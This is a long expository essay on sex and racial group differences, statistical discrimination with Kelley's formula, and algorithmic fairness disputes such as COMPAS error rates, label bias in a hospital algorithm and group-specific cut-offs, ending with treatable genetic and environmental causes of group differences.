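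Boys are also more physically aggressive long before puberty. Raymond Baillargeon and colleagues reported in 2007 that 5% of Canadian boys and 1% of girls were frequently aggressive at 17 months. Adult hormone levels can't explain that, but hormones before birth or early differences in treatment might. Male violence can be reduced, whatever its origin. In a randomised trial in Chicago, a programme that taught teenage boys to slow down and reconsider their first reactions cut their arrests for violent crime by almost half while it ran, but the reduction did not clearly last.

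### Girls exposed to high levels of androgens

Girls with *congenital adrenal hyperplasia* (CAH), a genetic condition, produce high levels of androgens before birth, but their parents usually raise them as girls. More than a dozen studies in several countries have found that these girls prefer more male-typical toys, playmates and activities than other girls do, according to *Early androgen exposure and human gender development*. Many of the studies compared the girls with their unaffected sisters, which keeps family background similar.

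CAH also disrupts other hormones, called corticosteroids, and is treated with them. Corticosteroids are unlikely to explain the girls' play, because boys with CAH have the same disruption and treatment but don't play in more male-typical ways. *Fetal Androgens and Human Sexual Orientation* discusses the harder objection that parents may treat the girls differently because they are often born with partly masculine genitals. Vickie Pasterski and colleagues tested this in 2005 by watching parents and children play. The parents encouraged daughters with CAH to play with girls' toys, and praised them for it more than they praised their unaffected daughters. Parents are therefore unlikely to cause the difference in toy choice, though other people or a girl's own awareness of her condition might still influence it.

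Toy preference is also one of the largest known psychological sex differences. *Parent-Reports of Sex-Typed Play Preference in Preschool Children* reports a difference of about three standard deviations by preschool age, roughly twenty times the gap in mathematics. The difference is smaller when researchers watch children than when parents fill in questionnaires. It is modest at around age one, so experience may add to it. Some monkeys seem to show similar preferences, which is hard to attribute to human upbringing.

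Androgens may affect adult life by shaping interests. In 2011 Adriene Beltz and colleagues found that women and girls with CAH were more interested than their unaffected sisters in occupations that involve things rather than people. *Preschool Gender-Typed Play Behavior Predicts Adolescent Gender-Typed Occupational Interests* (Kung, 2021) linked play at age 3 to career interests at 13 in British children without the condition, but the same early disposition could cause both. Pasterski's group also found more aggression in girls with CAH. But Marcia Collaer and Melissa Hines pooled the studies on spatial ability in 2020 and found no sign that CAH improves it in girls. Many researchers had expected spatial ability to explain boys' lead in mathematics.

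### Are differences larger in more equal countries?

Some sex differences are larger in countries where men and women are more equal. Researchers call this the *gender-equality paradox*, because if unequal treatment caused the differences, we might expect them to shrink as countries become more equal. In *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues (2024) reviewed 54 articles and reanalysed 27 large studies and meta-analyses. Differences in personality, verbal ability, memory for events and negative emotions were larger in countries with better living conditions, while differences in mathematics, sexual behaviour and the qualities people want in a partner were smaller. Measures of national wealth predicted the size of the differences best, so equality itself may not explain the pattern.

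Some psychologists infer that prosperity and freedom let inborn preferences show. That could explain the results for personality, but not why other differences shrink. The 2023 review *Linking gender differences with gender equality* describes a different possibility for reading, that efforts to raise girls' mathematics scores in Western countries also improved their reading, where they were already ahead. Thomas Breda and colleagues found in 2020 that the stereotype of mathematics as a subject for boys is stronger in richer and more equal countries. A country may therefore score well on an equality index and still steer girls away from mathematics.

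The best-known version of the paradox is also the least well supported. In 2018 Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary reported that women earned a smaller share of science and engineering degrees in more equal countries. Sarah Richardson and colleagues could not reproduce the result using the ordinary share of degrees, and found that it depended on which index of equality they used. Comparisons of personality have another weakness, because they rely on self-report questionnaires. Women in one country may compare themselves with other women, while women in another compare themselves with everybody, which would change the apparent gap even if nobody's behaviour differed.

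### What one biological difference implies about others

There is good evidence that prenatal androgens influence children's play, and it is stronger than the evidence for any inborn cause of the gaps in pay or mathematics. An effect on play makes some effect on choice of occupation, and therefore on pay, more plausible. But any effect on occupation, pay or mathematics has to be measured separately, and the wage for an occupation depends on employers and markets as well as on who wants to do the work.

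Inborn sex differences are little evidence for inborn racial ones. Boys and girls inherit their 22 pairs of non-sex chromosomes from the same parents at random, so they have the same average polygenic scores for every trait. A genetic cause of a sex difference must therefore begin with the sex chromosomes, which differ between nearly all men and women. A genetic cause of a racial gap in test scores would instead require thousands of variants with tiny effects to be, on balance, more common in one group. Consistency requires only the same standard of evidence for both claims, though hereditarians sometimes say that anyone who accepts inborn sex differences should also accept inborn racial ones. The evidence on toy preference includes a known hormone, a natural experiment that many research teams have repeated, and a comparison with sisters. Nobody has found equivalent evidence for a genetic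 cause of the Black-white gap in IQ.

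## Is it fair to judge a person by statistics about a group?

An employer who can't tell how good two applicants would be at a job may think it worth considering the averages for their groups, without needing to know why those averages differ. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means using a visible characteristic, such as race or sex, to estimate something relevant that the decision-maker can't observe. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s.

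Statistical discrimination is different from prejudice. In Gary Becker's older theory, employers dislike members of a group and will give up some profit to avoid them. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys newer models in which employers have no such dislike and are only trying to make the most of incomplete information.

Employers may also be wrong about the averages. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) treats mistaken beliefs as a third source of discrimination, and reports that fewer than 7% of the economics papers reviewed from 1990 to 2018 considered it. Correcting the figures would only change the behaviour of employers who had them wrong. It is harder to say what, if anything, is wrong with relying on an accurate average than to criticise an employer for relying on a false one.

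### Kelley's formula

The psychologist Truman Kelley devised a formula for estimating a person's true ability from a test score and the average of the person's group:

estimate = reliability × person's score + (1 − reliability) × group average

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest comes from random error, such as lucky guesses. A score far above the average probably includes some good luck, so the best estimate of the person's true score is a little closer to the average.

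Suppose two groups average 100 and 85, and one applicant from each scores 110.

| Reliability of the test | Estimate for applicant from group averaging 100 | Estimate for applicant from group averaging 85 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 109 | 107.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 107.5 | 103.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 106 | 100 | 6 |

Phelps's estimate of a worker's productivity has the same form. In both cases, better evidence about the individual reduces the weight given to the group average. If one test has a reliability of 0.6, averaging it with a second test of the same kind raises the reliability to 0.75, and the difference falls from 6 points to 3.75. The relevant group averages also depend on what else the employer knows. If both applicants have similar degrees and work records, the employer should use the averages for people with those degrees and records, and the gap between those averages may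 be much smaller than 15 points.

The formula doesn't include the cause of the gap. A hereditarian and an environmentalist who agree that the gap is 15 points will get the same two estimates. A genetic explanation therefore gives an employer no extra statistical reason to consider race, and an environmental explanation doesn't make the estimates less accurate.

Brennan (2022) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates* that the formula conflicts with some standard assumptions of test theory, in which a person's errors average out to zero over many tests. If two people both have a true ability of 110 and the test's reliability is 0.6, their estimates will average 106 for the one in the higher-scoring group and 100 for the one in the lower-scoring group. So the formula is right on average about people with the same *score*, but it underestimates able people, especially if their group scores lower.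 Disputes over formal fairness criteria are partly about whether it matters more to be accurate about people with the same score or people with the same ability.

Statistical discrimination can occur even when two groups have the same average. In Phelps's second case, the test is less reliable for one group than for the other. Suppose the average is 100 and reliability is 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for the other. If an applicant from each group scores 120, the employer estimates their abilities at 118 and 112. If both score 80, the estimates are 82 and 88, so the less reliable test helps applicants who score below average and harms those who score above it.

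These effects cancel out if employers hire everyone and pay them according to their estimated ability, but not if they hire only the applicants with the highest estimates. If true ability has an SD of 15 points in both groups, about 1.8% of the first group will have estimates above 130, compared with 0.5% of the second. Fang and Moro describe a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which, when there are many more applicants than jobs, nearly every job goes to the group that employers have better information about.

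### The case for using group averages

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that nobody can avoid generalising. Even an exam result helps an employer judge an applicant only because people with good results have generally done well. Rules that ignore individual differences can also be cheaper and more predictable than judging every case. One of his examples is a fixed retirement age for airline pilots, which applies even to the many older pilots who still fly well.

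Car insurance priced by age fits this argument well. American drivers aged 16 to 19 are almost three times as likely as older drivers to be in a fatal crash per mile driven, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. A new driver has no record, so the insurer has to rely on averages. If it ignored age, older drivers would pay for younger drivers' crashes. As a driver builds up a record, age should count for less. Actuaries make this adjustment with a weighted average much like Kelley's, which they call *credibility*.

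The argument is weaker for a job applicant who has taken a test. Suppose two groups are equal in size, their average scores differ by 15 points, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the test's reliability is 0.6, an employer who ignores group membership will typically misjudge an applicant's ability by about 7.8 points, and one who considers it will misjudge by about 7.3. If the reliability is 0.9, the typical error is about 4.5 points either way. An employer who marks applicants down for race therefore gains little accuracy, and could usually gain more by using a more reliable test.

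But using race still improves accuracy slightly, so accuracy alone doesn't rule it out. Schauer accepts that there can be good reasons to exclude race even when it is predictive, one being that people tend to give it too much weight. That reason doesn't apply to a formula that gives race exactly the weight the data support.

### Treating people as individuals

The most familiar objection is that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of a well-qualified, ambitious woman whom an employer passes over because women leave work to raise children more often than men. She has never considered doing so, and she can fairly ask the employer not to judge her by her group.

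The objection is too broad if it means that nobody should ever judge a person by group membership. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a lost five-year-old in a supermarket who sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child does nothing wrong in judging the stranger by apparent group membership.

Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower requirement. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, an insurer may consider age as long as it also considers the driving record, but the employer may also use Kelley's formula, because race is one more piece of relevant information. Beeghly adds the case of a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. He may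 have used all the information he could reasonably get, yet he still seems to wrong them.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy. In a later version that Beeghly quotes, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how that person has chosen to live, and must not disparage the person's ability to choose. An insurer can meet both conditions by treating a young driver's risk as a probability and lowering the price after years of safe driving. An employer who throws away an application because of the applicant's race fails the first condition, but one who gives the whole application full weight and then subtracts a few points for race seems to meet both. Eidelson (2020) argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that racial inferences need not be disrespectful.

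Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, object that autonomy and individuality are different, since wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy but doesn't obviously ignore their individuality. They propose that treating people as individuals means paying attention to them as agents, with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. A racial group has no intentions of its own, so judging people only by race ignores their intentions. Pricing a new driver's insurance by age alone seems to do the same, yet most people accept it. These accounts explain what is wrong with looking at an applicant's race *instead of* the applicant's record, but they have trouble with an employer who considers both.

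### Demeaning treatment and past injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's account separates the two cases more clearly. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that discrimination is wrong when it *demeans* people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth from a position of some power over them. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning, not on the decision-maker's motives or whether anyone feels insulted. Charging a 17-year-old more for insurance doesn't imply that teenagers are inferior, and every adult has been that age. Marking down a Black applicant repeats a judgement of inferiority that American law and custom enforced for centuries.

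This explains why the same statistical reasoning can be acceptable with age and wrong with race. But people disagree about social meaning, especially when a formula is secret and makes only a small adjustment. Lennie (2025) objects that accounts based on demeaning or unequal treatment pay too little attention to how people's social environment limits their autonomy.

Lippert-Rasmussen instead holds that wrongful discrimination is wrong mainly because of the harm it does. This view also separates the cases, and it relies less on interpretation. A young driver pays more for only a few years, but a Black applicant may lose points with one employer after another for a whole career. However, the verdict then depends on how many employers make the same adjustment, so a single employer's adjustment might be only slightly wrong.

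Hellman has also argued for a duty not to *compound* injustice. If a Black applicant's group scores lower on average because governments gave it worse schools, an employer who marks the applicant down because of that average is using the effects of one wrong as a reason to impose another disadvantage. Young drivers' inexperience isn't an injustice, so the duty doesn't apply to age-based insurance. The cause of the gap therefore matters to this duty, although it made no difference to Kelley's formula. But bad schools may also have lowered the applicant's own score, so the same duty would count against using the test at all. Hellman treats this duty as one reason to weigh against others, which leaves open how much it should count.

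### Beliefs that make themselves true

Employers can also create the averages they rely on. In Arrow's 1973 model and Coate and Loury's later version in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), two groups start out identical. Workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers can't see who has trained, so they judge workers by their group and an imperfect test.

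A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the groups can come to differ. A good job is worth $9,000 more to a worker than an ordinary one. On the test, one-third of trained workers clearly pass, two-thirds of untrained workers clearly fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. Employers give the good job to anyone they think is more likely than not to be trained. In both groups, 60% of people can train for less than $6,000, but only 20% can do so for less than $3,000.

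If employers expect 60% of a group to be trained, they accept its members' unclear results. A trained worker is then certain to get the good job, while an untrained one has a one-in-three chance. Training is therefore worth two-thirds of $9,000, or $6,000, and 60% train. If employers expect only 20% of the group to be trained, they accept only clear passes. Training then gives a one-in-three chance of the job and is worth $3,000, so 20% train. Employers' expectations are correct for both groups, but only because the way employers treat each group determines how many of its members train.

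Coate and Loury also studied a rule that makes employers give good jobs to both groups at the same rate. The rule can remove the stereotype, but doesn't always. In this example, if the second group is a small minority and employers still expect little of it, they may meet the quota by also accepting half of its clear failures. An untrained worker then has a two-in-three chance of getting the good job, so training is again worth only $3,000 and employers' low expectation persists.

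The model shows what could happen, not how often it does. Some evidence of a related effect comes from French supermarkets, where Dylan Glover and colleagues reported in 2017 that minority cashiers worked more slowly and were absent more often on shifts with more biased managers. But Neal and Johnson's finding that higher test scores raised Black and white wages by similar amounts suggests that weaker rewards for skill were not a major cause of the American gap by 1990. Insurance can weaken incentives in a similar way. If the price depended only on age, driving carefully would not lower it.

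### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers think a belief about a person can be morally wrong in itself, even if no one acts on it. They often discuss the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian. While he was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995, a white woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose most of the Black people in the building were staff. Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that in such cases, people in a society divided by race must either ignore relevant statistics or absorb racial associations that distort their thinking elsewhere.

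In an example from Rima Basu, a waiter uses statistics about tipping to conclude that a Black diner will tip badly, and turns out to be right. Basu thinks the belief still wrongs the diner. One explanation is *moral encroachment*, the view that the evidence needed to justify a belief depends partly on what is morally at stake. Sarah Moss similarly argues that anyone judging a person by statistics often has a moral duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception. Someone who keeps that possibility in mind can't claim to *know* what the person is like from the statistics alone.

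Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that ordinary standards of evidence are enough. If 80% of the Black people in the club were staff, the evidence supported the belief that Franklin was *probably* staff, but the woman assumed that he was. Her belief was careless as well as offensive, so morality need not change the standard of evidence. This is a good reply to many of the examples, though it works less well when the statistics are very strong or the person believes only that something is probable.

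The employer's case is of that second kind, because estimating 100 instead of 106 is not a flat belief that the applicant is unqualified. So requiring more evidence for flat beliefs doesn't forbid the employer to make this adjustment, or an insurer to regard a 17-year-old as a higher risk. Moss's duty might still count against the employer's estimate, since Moss applies it to beliefs about probabilities too. But one can object to marking the applicant down without settling this. Hiring is an action, and someone who separates questions of evidence from questions of morality can accept that 100 is the more accurate estimate and still hold that the employer should treat the two applicants alike.

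## What happens when a decision system reproduces, corrects or ignores a group difference?

An employer interviewing two applicants can decide on the spot whether to consider their groups, but the designers of an automated scoring system have to decide in advance for everyone it will score. They can *reproduce* a group difference by including group membership in the inputs and making the most accurate predictions the data allow. They can *ignore* it by leaving group membership out of the inputs. Or they can *correct* it by adjusting the training data, the scores or the cut-off for a decision.

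The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some American judges use such ratings to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. COMPAS uses more than 100 facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal history, but not race.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS ratings from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

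Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that individual scores were also about equally reliable. Among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right, but they were using different criteria of fairness. Three are common:

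- *Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group.
- *Equalized odds* means that every group has the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Here, the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk.
- *Demographic parity* means that every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate.

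COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but fails equalized odds. Demographic parity played little part in the dispute over COMPAS. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers that criterion better suited to hiring and admissions than to predicting crime.

### Why COMPAS couldn't satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that the error rates ProPublica criticised follow from the equal reliability that Northpointe defended. The proof uses the *base rate*, which is the share of a group that reoffends, and *precision*, which is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. For any group:

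false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

Suppose a program has a precision of 80% and misses 30% of reoffenders in each of two groups, but the groups have different base rates. The table shows what happens with 2,000 people in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 700 | 280 |
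| Non-reoffenders | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The program is equally reliable for both groups, yet people in the first group who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the second. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 4.4% with the same precision, the program would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. No program can have the same precision, false-positive rate and false-negative rate for both groups unless their base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Even perfect predictions would violate demographic parity, because a larger share of the first group reoffends. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration conflicts in a similar way with equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome.

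Like Kelley's formula, this one doesn't include causes, so a difference in base rates would force the same choice whether it came from genes, poverty or bad schools. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have met both sides' standards.

### Do unequal error rates show bias?

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates can arise without any bias. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk is above a fixed level. If one group has more high-risk people, the judge will detain more of its members, including more who would not have reoffended.

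Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a risk model that didn't use race. A single cut-off that detained 30% of all defendants detained 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. Two groups with the same average risk can still have different error rates if risk varies more in one of them.

Designers can also equalise false-positive rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel discarded information that separated low-risk from high-risk Black defendants until the two racial groups' rates matched. The scores for Black defendants were then barely better than guesses, so a system using them would choose which of these defendants to detain largely by chance rather than by how dangerous they were.

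This is a good reply to the claim that unequal error rates prove bias, but neither it nor calibration proves that COMPAS is unbiased. For example, a bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank will turn away many creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. Demographic parity can also mislead, because a model may favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the totals (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

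In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for bias more directly by comparing Black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. The Black defendants' risk scores were 12 to 19% higher. The paper calls this an effect of race, but it could also reflect differences between defendants that the data don't record.

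### Leaving the group out

Leaving race out of COMPAS didn't remove the racial difference in its scores, because other inputs act as *proxies*, variables that carry information about group membership. For example, Black defendants in Broward County were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their model, its predictions didn't improve. In this case, reproducing the group difference and ignoring it would have produced almost the same scores.

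Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a formula that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who interprets scores the same way for both sexes will therefore jail some women while releasing men who are more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

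Ignoring the group can also lead an employer to choose the wrong people. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, repeat an example from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. In a minority group, the most talented people study science and the less talented go into finance, while the majority does the opposite. An employer who ignores group membership will learn from the whole population that finance graduates are more talented, and will then hire the less talented members of the minority.

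Some designers go further and try to remove the information that proxies carry. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues tested this approach on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026). They trained ordinary models without the group variable, then checked whether a second program could recover the group from a model's *internal representation*, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. Given the X-ray models' representations of one male and one female patient, the second program could tell which was which about 98% of the time.

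The researchers then removed as much of this information as they could. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The error gap is the difference in error rates between groups, which would be zero under equalized odds.

| Prediction task | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy after removal | Error gap, ordinary model | Error gap after removal |
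|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, United States | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| High-status job, Netherlands | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Crime in US communities | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Fluid in the lungs, X-ray | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

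Removing group information reduced accuracy in every task. It widened the error gap in four tasks and narrowed it in three, so it can create new bias but doesn't always. The researchers had deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, which made the groups differ more than they really do and probably made the loss of accuracy larger. In the X-ray models, sex could still be partly recovered, which may be why accuracy fell so little.

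Removing all information about group membership reduces accuracy because the model must then select both groups at the same rate. If the true rates are 50% and 20%, and the model selects 35% of each group, it must wrongly reject at least 15% of the first group and wrongly select at least 15% of the second. At any common rate, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points.

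Parikh and colleagues had more success with a milder method, which removes group information only among people with the same outcome. In the Dutch data, this kept accuracy at 0.89 and reduced the error gap to 0.03. However, the method tends to make scores less well calibrated between groups, as expected given the conflict between the criteria.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A system that is accurate by every measure can still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. *Label bias* occurs when the recorded outcome (the label) measures the real outcome differently in different groups.

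*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped an American hospital choose patients for extra care, such as access to dedicated nurses. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for this care if their scores were in the top 3%. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

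The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, and cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

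Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on selection in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models, again without using race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second comparison is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be.

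Changing the label made the model worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients whom the illness model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But this doesn't matter much if the purpose is to find sick people.

Label bias is harder to fix in criminal justice. Suppose 30% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 70% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 21% and 15%, and a model that predicts arrests accurately will overstate the first group's relative risk. Hospitals can check costs against blood tests and diagnoses, but courts have no comparable record of undetected crime. Designers often predict arrests for violent offences instead, since those records are more reliable.

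A model can also exaggerate a group difference in its training data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained an ordinary model to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk ratings. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. One likely reason is that yes-or-no predictions discard uncertainty. If 60% of people with a given set of characteristics had high-risk ratings, the model may predict a high-risk rating for all of them.

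### What correction costs, and who pays

Designers can correct a group difference at several stages. Wu and colleagues describe methods that give some training examples more weight or change their labels, methods that penalise a model during training if groups' average scores differ, and methods that change the model's decisions afterwards. The last kind includes setting a separate cut-off for each group, which designers can do without retraining the model.

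Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that setting a separate cut-off for each group is the most efficient way to achieve demographic parity or equal false-positive rates. They estimated the downsides using data on 3,377 Broward County defendants, assuming that 30% would be detained under every rule. In the table, "low-risk" defendants are those who would have been released under a single cut-off for everyone.

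| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Equalizing false-positive rates between groups helps some people and harms others. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. A single cut-off for everyone would then be a risk of 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that equal false-positive rates would require cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (They print these figures the other way round, but their explanation fits only this order.) Under these cut-offs, a white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 28% risk would go free.

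Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% gain from this rule, and white defendants with risks between 17% and 25% lose. Since people mostly commit violence against others in their own community, Black neighbourhoods would also suffer more crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that both groups can end up worse off. This assumes that detention harms everyone equally, and they acknowledge that separate cut-offs might be justified if, for example, detention harms Black defendants more. Lending involves a similar trade-off. An easier cut-off gives more people loans, but those who default face fees and find it harder to borrow later.

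The estimated increase in crime also relies on arrest records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such estimates overstate the harm from fairness constraints, because a model that predicts arrests less accurately may still predict crime just as well. When they imposed demographic parity, accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others, though they seem to have measured accuracy against COMPAS's own ratings. They then counted errors using rearrest data. Their labels for the two kinds of error are inconsistent, but their explanation implies that non-reoffenders rated high-risk fell from 90 to 3, while reoffenders rated low-risk rose from 231 to 421. The model seems to have achieved parity by rating very few people high-risk.

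Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that accuracy in predicting arrests is a flawed measure of accuracy in predicting crime. But demographic parity fully corrects the records only if the groups' true rates of reoffending are equal, and nobody has shown that they are. They also say that no evidence shows Black Americans committing crimes at a significantly higher rate. This claim is too strong for homicide, where the large gap in victimisation doesn't depend on whom police arrest. Their argument is much more persuasive for minor drug offences.

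Correction doesn't always reduce the disparity it targets. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied separate cut-offs for each group in eight evaluations covering areas such as lending, health care and education. Where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the cut-offs reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than 5 points, the cut-offs increased it in 3 of 4. The failures among the large disparities disappeared when Narla excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs using data that the model hadn't trained on. Four cases are too few to establish a rule about small disparities, but they are a reason to measure a disparity before trying to correct it.

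A correction can also stop working when the population changes. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which two groups had equal base rates, removed the group information, and then tested them on data in which the base rates differed. The gap in selection rates grew from 2 to as much as 19 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues propose allowing false-negative rates to differ between groups by a small amount, such as five percentage points, which leaves designers more room to keep predictions accurate than exact equality does. Better data can sometimes avoid the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites studies in which researchers made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more information or accounting for bias in existing records.

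## Does the cause of a difference change what a decision system should do?

Neither Kelley's formula for estimating ability nor Chouldechova's formula for error rates has a term for the cause of a group difference. The cause still matters for some purposes, but often not the ones people have in mind when they argue about genes and culture.

A lender can predict defaults without knowing why people default, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose 8% of borrowers in one group default and 4% in another, because many people in the first group work at a cannery that closes every winter. A model trained on past loans will get both rates right. If the cannery starts running all year, defaults in the first group will fall, and the model will overstate that group's risk until it has enough new loans to learn from. A lender who knew the cause could correct the estimate sooner.

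Knowing only that a difference is genetic, or only that it is environmental, would not help a decision system much. The poor reading of Jencks's red-haired children, whom schools exclude, counts as genetic, but it would disappear once schools admitted them. Something less extreme seems to have happened to European women. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the heritability of women's schooling rose from 5% among those born in 1900–1909 to 58% among those born in 1980–1989, possibly because schools improved and social barriers fell. A rule that predicted in 1920 which girls would stay in school would probably have been inaccurate by 2000.

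Checking a system for bias raises the different causal question of whether the gap is real or comes from the measurement. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs was biased because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The researchers could establish this without knowing why Black patients were ill more often. Likewise, a test that exaggerated a gap in ability would still be biased even if genes contributed to the gap.

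### Genetic causes can be treatable

To choose a remedy, people need to know what can be changed. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that affects roughly one in 10,000 to 15,000 American newborns. Babies with the disorder lack a working form of the enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most protein, so it builds up and damages the brain. Without treatment, most develop severe intellectual disability. But hospitals test newborns' blood for the disorder, and affected babies who start a special low-protein diet within weeks usually grow up with IQs in the normal range.

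Lead poisoning is environmental and much harder to treat. In an American placebo-controlled trial of 780 young children with raised blood lead, the drug succimer lowered the lead in their blood but did not improve their later test scores. Preventing exposure works far better. After the United States removed lead from petrol and paint, the typical level in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1. Other kinds of help may also reduce some of the harm. In 2018 Stephen Billings and Kevin Schnepel found that exposed children in Charlotte, North Carolina, did better at school and got into less trouble if they qualified for services such as nutritional advice and lead removal than if they narrowly missed the threshold.

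Hereditarians can fairly reply that phenylketonuria is unusual. It comes from faults in one gene, whereas thousands of variants affect IQ, and no known diet counteracts them. But high heritability doesn't limit what a new treatment or kind of school could do. Rushton and Jensen themselves recommend research into ways to ameliorate the biological causes of group differences, so they don't regard those causes as fixed.

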